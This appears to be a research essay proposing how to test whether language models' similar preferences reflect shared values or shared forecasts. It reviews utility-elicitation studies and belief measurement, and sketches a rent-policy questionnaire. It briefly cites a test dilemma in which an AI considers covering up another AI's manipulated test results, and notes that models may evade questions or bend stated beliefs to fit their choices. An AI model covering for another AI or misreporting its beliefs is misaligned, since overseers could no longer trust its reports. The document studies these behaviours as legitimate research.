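# Testing whether AI models that share preferences also share values, by controlling for what each model believes

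## Why similar preferences need not mean similar values

Large language models have preferences in at least a thin sense, because a model that must choose between two outcomes picks one, and a few thousand of these choices can be combined into a ranking. Models from different developers produce similar rankings. This may be because they value the same things, but it may also be because they expect the same consequences. Two models that both predict that a vaccination campaign will save many lives at little cost will probably both favour it, whatever else they disagree about. To find out which explanation holds, a researcher has to measure what each model expects and then see how much of the agreement those expectations leave unexplained.

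Whether models share preferences because of shared values or shared beliefs affects how much anyone should rely on their agreement. If a shared forecast turns out to be wrong, new evidence would change the preferences of every model that relied on it, but correcting the forecast would not change any values the models share.

### Preference, utility, belief and value

A preference is a comparison between two outcomes. An agent may prefer x to y, prefer y to x, or be indifferent. If the comparisons cover every pair and never form a cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x), each outcome can be given a number, which decision theorists call its utility, so that the preferred outcome in any pair has the higher number.

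Few outcomes come with their effects settled. A new tax may lead to any of several states of the world, and how much an agent wants the tax depends on how likely each state is and how good each would be. The standard rule multiplies the two and adds up the products:

$$U(i)=\sum_k P(c_k \mid i)\,V(c_k)$$

Here i is an item, an outcome, policy or action whose desirability every model judges, and each c is a possible consequence of that item. P is the agent's belief, the probability it gives to a consequence if the item comes about. V is the value the agent places on that consequence, and U is the expected utility of the item.

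Economists use "utility" for both U and V. From here on, utility means U, the number that a researcher fits to a model's choices for a whole item, and value means V. A consequence belief is the probability or size that a model assigns to a factual effect of an item. A weight is how much a model's utility for an item changes when the model expects more of a given consequence. It is the closest thing to V that a researcher can estimate from data.

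Choices reveal only U, the left-hand side of the equation, and many different pairs of P and V give the same U.

### The finding that utilities converge

The question arises from a result that Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs having a legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models, 18 open-source and 5 proprietary, to choose between pairs of outcomes by answering "A" or "B". Because the order of the options can affect the answer, they presented each pair in both orders, and they sampled repeatedly to estimate the probability that a model would choose one outcome over the other. Five hundred outcomes make nearly 125,000 pairs, so they used an algorithm to select the comparisons likely to be most informative.

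To get from choices to numbers they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with its own mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{s}\right),\qquad d=\mu_x-\mu_y,\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

Here d is the gap between the two means, s is the combined noise of the two draws, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has the higher mean and the gap is large relative to the noise, the model chooses x nearly every time. If the means are equal, it chooses x half the time. Fitting the means and variances to the observed choices gives a list of 500 utilities for each model. For the largest models, the list is a fair summary of the choices, because the chance of finding a circular preference among three random outcomes fell below 1 percent.

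Mazeika and colleagues then computed the cosine similarity between each pair of models' lists of utilities. When each list averages zero, this equals raw agreement, the ordinary correlation between two models' utilities across items before any control for beliefs. They sorted the models by their score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, as a rough gauge of capability. Models with higher scores had more similar utilities, and this held across model families. As scores rose, the spread in utilities between models with neighbouring scores also shrank.

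Those utilities depend on the wording of the question used to elicit them. The prompt presents the two options as observations, followed by the question "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" A model has to infer what else would be true if each observation held, so its answer mixes that inference with its evaluation of the result. It has little to infer about a parrot but a great deal about AIs that own property. Two models could rank AI property ownership equally low because one expects economic disruption and dislikes it, while the other expects no disruption and objects on principle.

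Two further experiments by the same group suggest that models' utilities do mix beliefs with values. One looked at uncertain outcomes, such as a Democratic win in the 2028 US presidential election. The utility of that outcome came close to the average of the utilities of the individual candidates, weighted by how likely each was to be the winner. The prompt gave no probabilities, so the model must have supplied them. The other experiment used 20 small scenarios in which two starting situations led, with different probabilities, to a good or a bad ending. Larger models rated the starting situations largely as means to the endings, and this pattern disappeared when the experimenters substituted unrealistic probabilities. Both effects grew with scale, so the models whose utilities are most alike are also the ones whose utilities depend most on their beliefs.

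Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the convergence comes from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, because developers use overlapping texts. Large models' descriptions of the world grow more alike with scale, and the group suggests that their evaluations may too. This is plausible, but it doesn't settle whether the models share values, because they learn both facts and attitudes from the same texts. If their descriptions of the world converge, then their beliefs (P) converge, and their preferences (U) can converge as well even if their values (V) stay as far apart as before.

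Later work has tested parts of this. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet tuned to be assistants, already produce similar output, and that assistant-style prompts make it more similar. This fits the pre-training explanation, although the study examined choices of metaphor, which are very different from utilities. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) refitted utilities with the same forced choices and the same Thurstonian model, and checked whether saving more members of a given religion, animal species or country scored higher than saving fewer, as it should. Across 21 combinations of model and subject, the rank correlation between the number saved and the utility averaged 0.9998. The fitting procedure evidently recovers an obvious ordering when there is one.

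*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the context in which a model is deployed changes how it ranks countries, then tested whether fitted utilities also shift with context, using 50 outcomes. If they do, the similarity between two models holds only for the setting in which both answered. A search in October 2026 found no independent replication of the convergence across models.

### Opposite reasons for the same choice

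Suppose a town is considering a bypass that might make its population rise or fall. Model A gives a rise a probability of 0.8, and it values a rise at +1 and a fall at −1. Its utility for the bypass is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. Model B gives a rise a probability of 0.2 and has the opposite values, −1 for a rise and +1 for a fall. Its utility is also 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6. Model C has A's values and B's probabilities.

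| Model | Probability of a rise | Value of a rise | Value of a fall | Utility of the bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | −1 | +1 | +0.6 |
| C | 0.2 | +1 | −1 | −0.6 |

A and B want the road equally even though they disagree about everything that matters to the decision, while A and C take opposite sides despite having identical values. Comparing preferences over more items may not reveal the difference between A's and B's values. If every item affects only the town's population, and B's probability of a rise is always one minus A's, then A and B assign the same utility to every item and their raw agreement is a perfect 1.

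*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015), an economics paper written in 1997, calls unanimity spurious when people share preferences but not their reasons for them. Mongin was arguing against the principle that society should adopt any preference all its members share. He imagined a poor, traditional country whose citizens all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in many foreign goods and customs, and welcomes the end of what it sees as a backward way of life. The other group treasures that way of life and expects too little traffic to harm it. Mongin argued that their unanimity gives an outside body no reason to build the bridge.

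Mongin's formal version has the same structure as the bypass example. Take an event E and two consequences, c and c′. One act yields c if E occurs and c′ if it does not, and the alternative act does the reverse. Someone who thinks E likelier than not and prefers c will choose the first act, but so will someone who thinks E unlikely and prefers c′, and neither is irrational. Mongin also showed that, in the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, if two people's probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of consequences in opposite ways, there are infinitely many pairs of acts on which they agree spuriously. The result covers a very rich set of conceivable acts and gives no estimate of how often the pattern occurs in a particular list of 500 outcomes.

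*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives a well-known example of what Mongin called spurious unanimity. Two gentlemen have agreed to a duel, and either may back out. Each values his own victory at 1, no duel at 0 and his own death at −5. A man who wins with probability p prefers to fight only if p − 5(1 − p) is above zero, so p must exceed five-sixths. Each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win, so both prefer to fight. They cannot both be right, and if they agreed on the probability of each man winning, at least one would back out. The same paper points out that the reverse is common in politics, where nearly everyone wants peace and prosperity but people disagree about how to achieve them.

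In these examples, contradictory beliefs conceal contradictory values. Language models may pose a different danger, because shared beliefs can also conceal different values. For example, one model might care only about incomes and another only about life expectancy. If both expect every policy on the list to raise or lower incomes and lifespans in the same proportion, they will rank the policies identically, with no factual disagreement to reveal that their values differ. They would disagree only about a policy that both expected to make people richer and shorten their lives.

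### Models share factual errors

Researchers study how similar different models' beliefs are by comparing their mistakes, because any two well-informed models will agree on many true answers, which makes that agreement poor evidence of a common source. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models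 also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

The chance baseline favors the conclusion that models make similar errors, because exam writers design some wrong options to be tempting, and two students who had never met would also fall for the same ones. Accurate models may share errors partly because the questions they still miss are the most misleading ones or have a faulty answer key. This hardly matters for comparing preferences, since capable models tend to believe the same things, including false ones, whatever the cause. Both leaderboards also draw on questions from MMLU, the exam Mazeika and colleagues used to sort their models. Utilities and factual errors therefore both grow more alike along much the same scale of capability, so the trend in utilities is not enough to show a trend in values.

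A small check suggests that the overlap persists in later models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level science questions. It used a stricter baseline that preserved each model's tendency to favour certain answer letters. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions (71 percent), compared with the 38 percent the baseline predicted. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a similar result. Claude Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 6 of 12 questions, which was not statistically significant.

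The beliefs at issue here are about what would happen if a policy went ahead, and forecasts are closer to these than answers to exam questions are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three function as a single oracle with some noise.

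That correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a good deal of independence between the models. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome coded 0 or 1, so the same outcome enters both models' errors and pushes the correlation up whatever the models believe. If two forecasters knew nothing and their probabilities scattered independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors would still correlate at about 0.86 on questions that resolve "yes" half the time. A more telling result from the same study is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their bias across five subject areas also correlated at 0.87 with that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed. This would make sense if the models had absorbed the bias from human writing, but five data points are weak evidence.

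### What counts as a belief in a language model

Controlling for what models believe assumes that they have beliefs, which sceptics deny because a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this objection confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them survive and reproduce. A network whose goal is to predict text might likewise track truth because doing so improves its predictions. Whether any existing model does this is an empirical question, and they allow that the answer may be no.

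The usual ways of measuring people's beliefs do not carry over to language models. Economists can offer people bets, or pay forecasters under a rule that rewards honesty the most, but a language model cannot collect the money and there is little reason to think money would motivate it. Decision theorists can also reconstruct a person's probabilities and values together from a rich enough set of choices, but Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that a model's behaviour is rich or stable enough for that. They propose searching the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) for a representation that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output. They set four conditions for calling such a representation a belief, each of which it can meet to varying degrees.

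Accuracy means that the beliefs a researcher reads from a model should mostly be correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer. This is a weak requirement by itself, because in any practical set of test sentences, the true ones are also the ones that are widely believed or easy to verify online. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on activations that separated true from false sentences with high accuracy. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

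Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts, a paraphrase should get the same verdict as the original, and degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers, but many things other than belief are also coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein include what most Westerners think among their examples.

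Uniformity requires that the same method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Early evidence was discouraging. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern marking truth could differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

Use requires that the model rely on the representation when it produces output. Researchers test this by altering the representation and checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. Use is hard to verify in general because a belief's effects depend on everything else in the model. For example, an honest system and a deceptive one would both perform better with true beliefs, but they would behave quite differently.

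Two of these conditions, accuracy and use, bear directly on the comparison of preferences. Accuracy is testable only where the truth is settled, and Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly exclude disputed economics and future world events from the test set. Beliefs about consequences mostly concern unsettled questions like these. A researcher must therefore validate a measure on easy facts and assume that it also works on contested ones, even though there is little evidence for that uniformity. Use matters because even an accurate probability explains nothing about a model's utilities if it doesn't affect the model's choices. The same is true of stated beliefs, the answers a model gives to direct questions, which need their own tests.

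### Whether anyone has run the full test

A complete test would fit utilities for several models and measure each model's beliefs about the consequences of the same items. It would then compute the residual agreement, which is the correlation between the parts of two models' utilities that their own measured beliefs do not predict. A limited literature search in October 2026 found no published study that does all of this, though one may exist.

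Separate studies have covered parts of this test. Mazeika and colleagues compared utilities across models, and Kim and colleagues compared factual errors. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) comes closest to combining choices with direct questions. It infers a model's priorities from its decisions and compares them with what the same model says about itself when asked. The test described here must also compare models with each other and account for their beliefs about the world.

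## Choosing the preference items and the factual questions

### Items whose effects are in doubt

A test that separates beliefs from values needs items on which a model's beliefs can affect its preference. Policies and actions work well because their effects are uncertain. To judge a road toll, a model has to estimate the toll's effect on traffic, shop sales and air quality. A fully described end state leaves much less to estimate. For example, Mazeika and colleagues' list of outcomes includes "A human is happy for ten minutes", and a model's utility for it can depend on little except how much the model values ten minutes of happiness.

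An item with an uncertain outcome helps only if the models forecast that outcome differently. A vaccination campaign is a poor item because probably no capable model expects it to fail, so the researcher can't tell whether a model with a different forecast would still favour it. Subtracting the part of each utility that the forecast predicts doesn't solve this, because it also removes the models' shared concern about deaths. A toll is a better item if one model expects it to cut traffic by a fifth and another expects no change, because the researcher can then check whether their preferences differ too.

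To find policies on which the models' beliefs differ, a researcher can ask every model the factual questions about a large pool of policies and keep those with the most varied answers. Selecting the largest differences also selects for noise, so the researcher should discard these pilot answers and ask the questions again. The selected policies will also be unusually contentious, so the researcher should compute raw agreement on them rather than use a figure from an earlier study. The list should include policies that improve one outcome but worsen another, such as a higher speed limit that saves time but causes more deaths.

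Existing lists of preference items need editing. The 136 policy proposals in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* include "Expand the Child Tax Credit and make it fully refundable to reduce child poverty", which five of the seven models tested ranked in their top three. The item should leave out "to reduce child poverty", because that phrase gives the model a prediction of what the policy will achieve. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) needed outcomes that come in degrees for *Incoherent Values?*, so they dropped all-or-nothing policies from Mazeika and colleagues' list, including a Washington State wealth tax and the abolition of the US Electoral College. The dropped policies are good candidates for this test, because reasonable forecasters disagree about what they would do.

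### Listing the consequences

For each group of items, the researcher needs a short list of effects that a model might care about. Good sources include official impact assessments, the arguments of supporters and opponents, and specialists in the subject. Language models can suggest more effects, but the researcher should use only models outside the comparison. A list written by one of the compared models would favour the effects that model tends to mention, so the belief control would work better for it than for the others.

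The researcher should fix the list and exact wording of the questions before seeing any preferences. Otherwise it would be easy to keep adding effects until the agreement disappeared, or to stop while some was left. Even irrelevant questions appear to explain some of a model's preferences. With 136 items, five columns of random numbers would account for about 4 percent of the variance in a model's utilities on average, and 60 columns would account for about 44 percent. But a short list may omit effects that matter, and shared beliefs about those effects could be mistaken for shared values.

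Each effect then becomes a quantity that someone could in principle measure. "What is the probability that rents fall by 5 percent within three years?" is a usable question, although it still has to specify which rents and whether to adjust for inflation. "Will the policy be harmful?" is not usable because the answer depends on values as well as forecasts. A model that answers "probably" may expect less building than other models do, or it may expect the same amount and give more weight to the people who lose out. Its answer would correlate closely with its utility because both depend on its values. If the researcher counted that answer as a belief, the control would remove shared values along with shared forecasts, and the models' agreement would seem to come from the forecasts alone.

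Words such as "affordable", "excessive" and "fair" cause a milder form of the same problem. One check is to ask a supporter and an opponent of the policy which measurement would settle the question. If they can't agree on one, the wording probably still contains a judgement.

Slanted wording can also change the answer to a factual question. *FramingQA* (2026) tested nine open models on questions from law, medicine, finance and robotic simulations, varying the phrasing but not the facts. Models that scored well on each version still answered inconsistently across versions. Asking for the number of building permits is therefore better than asking whether a rent limit will "choke off" construction. Spiro found that models overestimate the chance of "yes", which is a reason to ask about a rise in some versions and a fall in others.

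### A questionnaire for one policy

Suppose the item is a limit on rent increases. Every model reads the following description, both when it states a preference and when it makes a forecast:

> A US city of 600,000 people limits yearly rent increases for sitting tenants to 3 percent from 1 January 2028. Landlords may set any rent for a new tenant. The limit stays in force for ten years. In 2026 the city issued permits for 2,000 new rental homes, and 20 percent of its renting households moved.

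The city is invented and has no name, so a model's attitude to San Francisco or Houston cannot affect its answer. The background figures give all the models the same starting point for their estimates.

| Effect | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rents of sitting tenants | What is the probability that, on 1 January 2031, the median rent of tenants who moved in before 2028 is at least 5 percent lower, after inflation, than it was on 1 January 2028? | 0 to 100% |
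| Rents for newcomers | What is the probability that, on 1 January 2031, the median advertised rent for a vacant home is at least 5 percent higher, after inflation, than it was on 1 January 2028? | 0 to 100% |
| New building | For how many new rental homes will the city issue permits in 2028, 2029 and 2030 together? | A number |
| Moving | What percentage of renting households will move out of their home during 2030? | 0 to 100% |
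| Evictions | How many eviction cases will landlords file in 2030 for every 1,000 renting households? | A number |

The list covers effects that supporters of rent limits tend to cite (cheaper and more secure homes for existing tenants) and those that opponents tend to cite (less building and higher rents for newcomers). None of the questions is about whether an effect is good. People disagree even about whether it is good for tenants to move less often, which can mean that they feel secure or that they are stuck.

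An answer to one of these questions is not yet an effect of the policy. If a model gives a 30 percent chance that newcomers' rents will rise, it may have given 30 percent without the limit too. The effect of item i on consequence k is the difference

$$e_k(i)=b_k(i)-b_k(0)$$

where b(i) is the model's answer if the policy goes ahead and b(0) is its answer for the same city without the policy. The researcher therefore also asks all five questions about the city with no new policy.

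Estimating a model's weight for evictions takes items with different expected numbers of evictions, so one rent limit is not enough. The same five questions have to work for several dozen housing policies in the same city, such as a tax on empty homes, vouchers for poor tenants and permission to build six-storey blocks near stations. Because the city is constant, the no-policy answer is the same for every item. The model therefore needs to give it only once, and it does not affect any correlation across items.

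### How the way of asking creates agreement

If an artefact in the preference questions pushes all the models in the same direction, it raises their raw agreement. Controlling for beliefs will not remove this extra agreement, because the artefact is unrelated to beliefs, so the residual agreement will look like shared values.

Forced choice can make two indifferent models appear to share a preference. Models with no preference between two outcomes must still pick one, and if both pick the more familiar phrase, their fitted utilities will agree. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, revisited Mazeika and colleagues' comparisons of lives in different countries and found that the main result did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

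Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, examined forced choice in 24 models. They asked the models which of two abstract values, such as privacy and truthfulness, they would prioritise, and allowed them to answer that the two were equal or that it depended. These neutral answers made up 48 to 100 percent of responses, depending on the model. They compared the ranking of 16 values from these direct questions with a ranking inferred from forced choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation was about 0.2 when the direct questions also forced a choice and about 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

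The rise suggests that a model's choices are more informative when it is free to abstain. The later fall is harder to interpret, because Mahajan and colleagues left neutral answers out of the rankings and some models then had few choices left to rank. A model may also have a leaning but answer neutrally because developers trained it to avoid taking sides. It therefore makes sense to run both formats and count a neutral answer as half a vote for each option. The format can also change conclusions about capability. Among the 16 models with a capability score, more capable models showed a closer match between the two rankings when the direct questions allowed neutrality (a correlation of 0.58), but not under forced choice (−0.2). Mazeika and colleagues' finding that utilities converge with capability is based on forced choice.

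Option order is easier to deal with, because showing each pair in both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, turns a purely positional answer into a tie. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias is concentrated in choices between options of similar utility, where a small bias can decide the answer. If a researcher always showed the same outcome first, a common bias towards "A" would look like a common preference. A common bias is plausible, because *One Bias After Another* (2026) also found position bias in reward models, which score answers during training and could pass the bias on to the models they train.

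Reversing the order does not control for the effects of wording. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave models from several families two logically equivalent versions of a choice and collected 1,640 answers to each. Option B received 4.3 percent of the answers to one version and 68.8 percent to the other. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model was more likely to choose a premium option after a cue about pleasure than after a cue about practical use. Describing the purchase as a special treat raised the rate by 248 percent compared with calling it a normal purchase. That may be sensible, since a treat is a reason to spend more. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account is a weaker reason, but it still raised the rate by 36 percent.

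Even the layout of a survey can change a model's answers. Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions, varying only the direction of the answer scale and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between the average answers of people in different countries.

A researcher can limit these effects by having two people write each item independently and fitting a separate set of utilities to each version. The researcher then compares model A's utilities from the first version with model B's from the second. Agreement that depends on a particular phrase should disappear, but a bias that both versions trigger will remain.

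### Stated preferences, dilemmas and behaviour

The questions so far measure stated preferences. Researchers can also infer preferences from what a model chooses to do in a concrete situation, and the two methods can give very different results. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, wrote the dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues later used. In one, an AI must decide whether to cover up another AI's manipulated test results to keep promising clinical trials running. The rank correlation between stated priorities and those revealed by choices was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models placed privacy 14th of 16 values when asked directly and first in their choices. With only 16 values, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero, but the stated and revealed rankings clearly do not match closely.

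The revealed rankings were more consistent across contexts than the stated rankings were across phrasings, and Chiu and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer the revealed rankings. But they are less suitable for a test that controls for beliefs, because each of the 3,000 dilemmas would need its own list of consequences. The choice about the clinical trials, for example, depends on whether a cover-up would really save patients. Direct questions about policies are more practical, provided that all the models answer in the same format and at similar length. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, found only weak correlations between the value preferences they inferred from short answers and those they inferred from long ones.

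Fitted utilities may also fail to guide what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the text won. That outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own utilities. Three other models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promise. Leaving out ties, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6), which is not significantly better than chance. Texts written with an added instruction to make a great effort won 76.8 percent of the time, so the judges could detect better work.

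A model might ignore the prize because it doesn't believe in the sponsor. However, texts written for harmful causes won only 40.5 percent of the time against texts written with no sponsor, so the promise had some influence. That influence could be a trained reaction to harmful content that doesn't depend on the model's utilities. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used those preferences to predict the models' moves in the final round of several games, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model took for itself. Matching fitted utilities therefore show that models rank outcomes similarly, but they don't establish whether the models would act the same way.

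### Coherence when an outcome changes by degrees

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether utilities stay coherent when an outcome gets slightly better or worse. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a ladder. The happiness ladder, printed in full on MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?* page, runs from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy of a person's life. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, repeating each comparison 20 times. A coherent model should choose the ladder outcome at least as often at each higher step.

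When choosing between two steps of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. When they chose between each step and a fixed alternative, only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences had no drop in the likelihood of choosing the step as it improved, averaged over 16 model configurations. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for example, twice became less likely to choose human happiness over saving an alligator when the happiness increased.

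This standard is demanding, since one dip in six steps counts as a failure. If dips were independent and equally likely at each step, a pass rate of 59.5 percent would mean that about 8 percent of steps went the wrong way. Some dips may also come from wording. One of the two in the alligator example occurs at the original outcome, which is described in seven words, while the other descriptions are much longer. The pass rate can also make a model look better than it is, because a flat sequence passes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent, but its choices hardly changed from step to step. It had also written the ladders, and a belief questionnaire should not be written by a model it will be used to test.

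The broad trends were much more regular than the individual steps. The best-fitting steadily rising or falling curve accounted for 93 percent of the variation in a typical ladder. Fitted utilities can therefore be used to compare widely spaced items, but small gaps between neighbouring items are not very reliable. Pass rates were lowest for personal freedom and religion, although the study had only three ladders on personal freedom and one on religion.

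### Separate conversations for forecasts and preferences

A model should state its preferences and its forecasts in separate conversations, with no shared memory. If it has just supported the rent limit, it may give an optimistic forecast of the limit's effects to stay consistent. Controlling for a forecast that followed from the preference would remove too much of the agreement. If the forecasts come first, five questions about rents and evictions draw attention to those effects and may give them more influence on the choice than usual. *FramingQA* also tested neutral questions that followed a slanted premise, and an earlier answer in the same conversation can act as such a premise. Each factual question should also have its own conversation, so that one odd answer does not affect the other four.

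Everything else should stay the same across these conversations, including the model version, the system prompt and the description of the policy. This applies especially to reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. A model that reasons only before choosing may work out that a rent limit would reduce building and so reject the policy. If it then answers the question about permits without reasoning, it may give a quick guess that has little to do with the forecast behind its choice. The control then removes too little, and some of the remaining agreement still comes from forecasts that the models share. Reasoning only before the factual questions causes the reverse mismatch, because the model chooses without the careful forecasting that it does for those questions.

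The mismatch could be large. In Ajayi and colleagues' study, turning reasoning on raised the pass rate of GPT-5.4 Nano from 25.3 to 58.2 percent and that of the full GPT-5.4 from 41.3 to 58.6 percent, while GLM-4.5 Hybrid's fell from 79.5 to 70.7 percent. Chiu and colleagues found little change in revealed priorities when they varied how much three models reasoned, but they did not test them with reasoning turned off. The safest design runs the whole test twice, once with reasoning before every answer and once without. The written reasoning behind the preferences can also show whether the models keep mentioning an effect that the questionnaire left out. That effect belongs in a new questionnaire for new items, because adding it to the current one would mean changing the list of effects after seeing the preferences.

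## Asking models what they believe

The simplest way to measure a model's belief about a policy's consequences is to ask. This stated belief is a useful control only if it tracks what the model expects when it judges the policy. Researchers have checked this by comparing the probabilities models state with their choices and their answers to related questions.

### Formats for the question

Most studies ask the model for a number. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, described a patient in one sentence and asked for the probability of a diagnosis, allowing only a two-line reply, with one line for "No" and one for "Yes". Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, let the model write out its reasoning before giving a number between 0 and 1. Numbers are easy to average and can distinguish a 3 percent risk from an 8 percent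 one.

A rating scale runs from "very unlikely" to "very likely", usually in five steps. The scale is coarse, and if a model calls every policy's risk "somewhat unlikely", the researcher can't tell which policies it considers riskier. Smolin and Wilder also offered models a choice of probability ranges. For kidney disease, which most of their patients did not have, the lowest range ended at about 5 percent and the highest began at about 30 percent.

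With bets, the researcher infers the probability from what the model accepts. If a bet pays r points when an event happens and costs one point when it doesn't, accepting is worthwhile on average when

$$p\,r>1-p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{1}{r+1}$$

A model that accepts at r = 4 but declines at r = 2 therefore puts the probability between 20 and 33 percent, if it is risk-neutral and cares about points. Neither assumption is safe. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) had models bet an invented currency in a test built on maths and logic questions, and lists as a limitation that it did little to convince them the currency mattered. In a few runs, the models spent more than they had.

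Another option is to ask for a number and announce a scoring rule. In one prompt, Yamin and colleagues told the model that they would score its answer by squared error. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p and reports q expects a loss of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p, so the best report is the forecaster's true belief. Under absolute error, the best report is instead 0 or 1 unless p is exactly one half. But announcing a rule like squared error encourages honest reports only if the model chooses its answers to get a good score.

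Researchers also estimate confidence by asking a yes-or-no question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the probability that the model assigns to "yes" as its next word. Counting can badly distort the estimate, because a model that thinks an event is 60 percent likely and always gives the likelier answer will say "yes" every time. For the questionnaire, it works better to ask for a number each time and average the numbers.

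### How an answer can mislead

A model may give different answers when asked the same question again. Yamin and colleagues asked each question five times, and the answers had an average standard deviation of about ten percentage points. The amount of variation depends on the model and the task. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B for probabilities of stock price movements, and 95 percent of its answers were identical in all five repeats.

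The wording of a question also adds error. When Yamin and colleagues added the sentence about squared error to their question, the models' answers moved by 0.12 (root mean square). Two independent answers with a standard deviation of 0.10 would differ by about 0.14 even with the same wording. Only Llama 4 Scout's answers, which moved by 0.22, clearly changed more than noise would explain. The other models' answers moved by 0.07 to 0.11, which is less than independent noise would produce, so the paired answers may not have been fully independent.

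A model may also have learned not to answer. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the probability that a patient had diabetes, but they often refused to give one, probably because of safety training. To get an estimate, the paper had to call the patients fictional, ask for a single letter and use the probability the model assigned to that letter. Refusals are easier to detect than cases where a model evades a question by saying 50 percent or repeating an official position, which look like real answers. Dropping the refused questions isn't a solution, because it removes the most sensitive policies from the comparison.

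Finally, a model may adjust its stated belief to fit a choice it has already made. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that the confidence models report depends more on how committed they are to an answer than on whether it is right. This is another reason to ask for forecasts and preferences in separate conversations. Separation doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a model that dislikes rent limits may form that opinion again while answering a question about building permits.

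### Testing stated beliefs against choices

Yamin and colleagues devised two tests of whether a stated probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions. Neither requires the researcher to know the model's utility function. Both assume that the model roughly maximises expected utility, perhaps with some randomness or a bias towards a default option, and that its utility depends only on its action and the true state of the world.

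The data come from two conversations about each case. In one, the model reads a description of a patient and states the probability p that the patient has a condition. In the other, it reads the same description and decides whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out, or defer. The researcher also knows the true diagnosis, θ, which the model never sees.

The sufficiency test checks whether the decision contains information about the diagnosis that the stated probability lacks. If p really is the belief behind the decision, then among patients with the same p, the decision should be unrelated to who is ill:

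$$\Pr(\text{action}\mid p,\theta)=\Pr(\text{action}\mid p)$$

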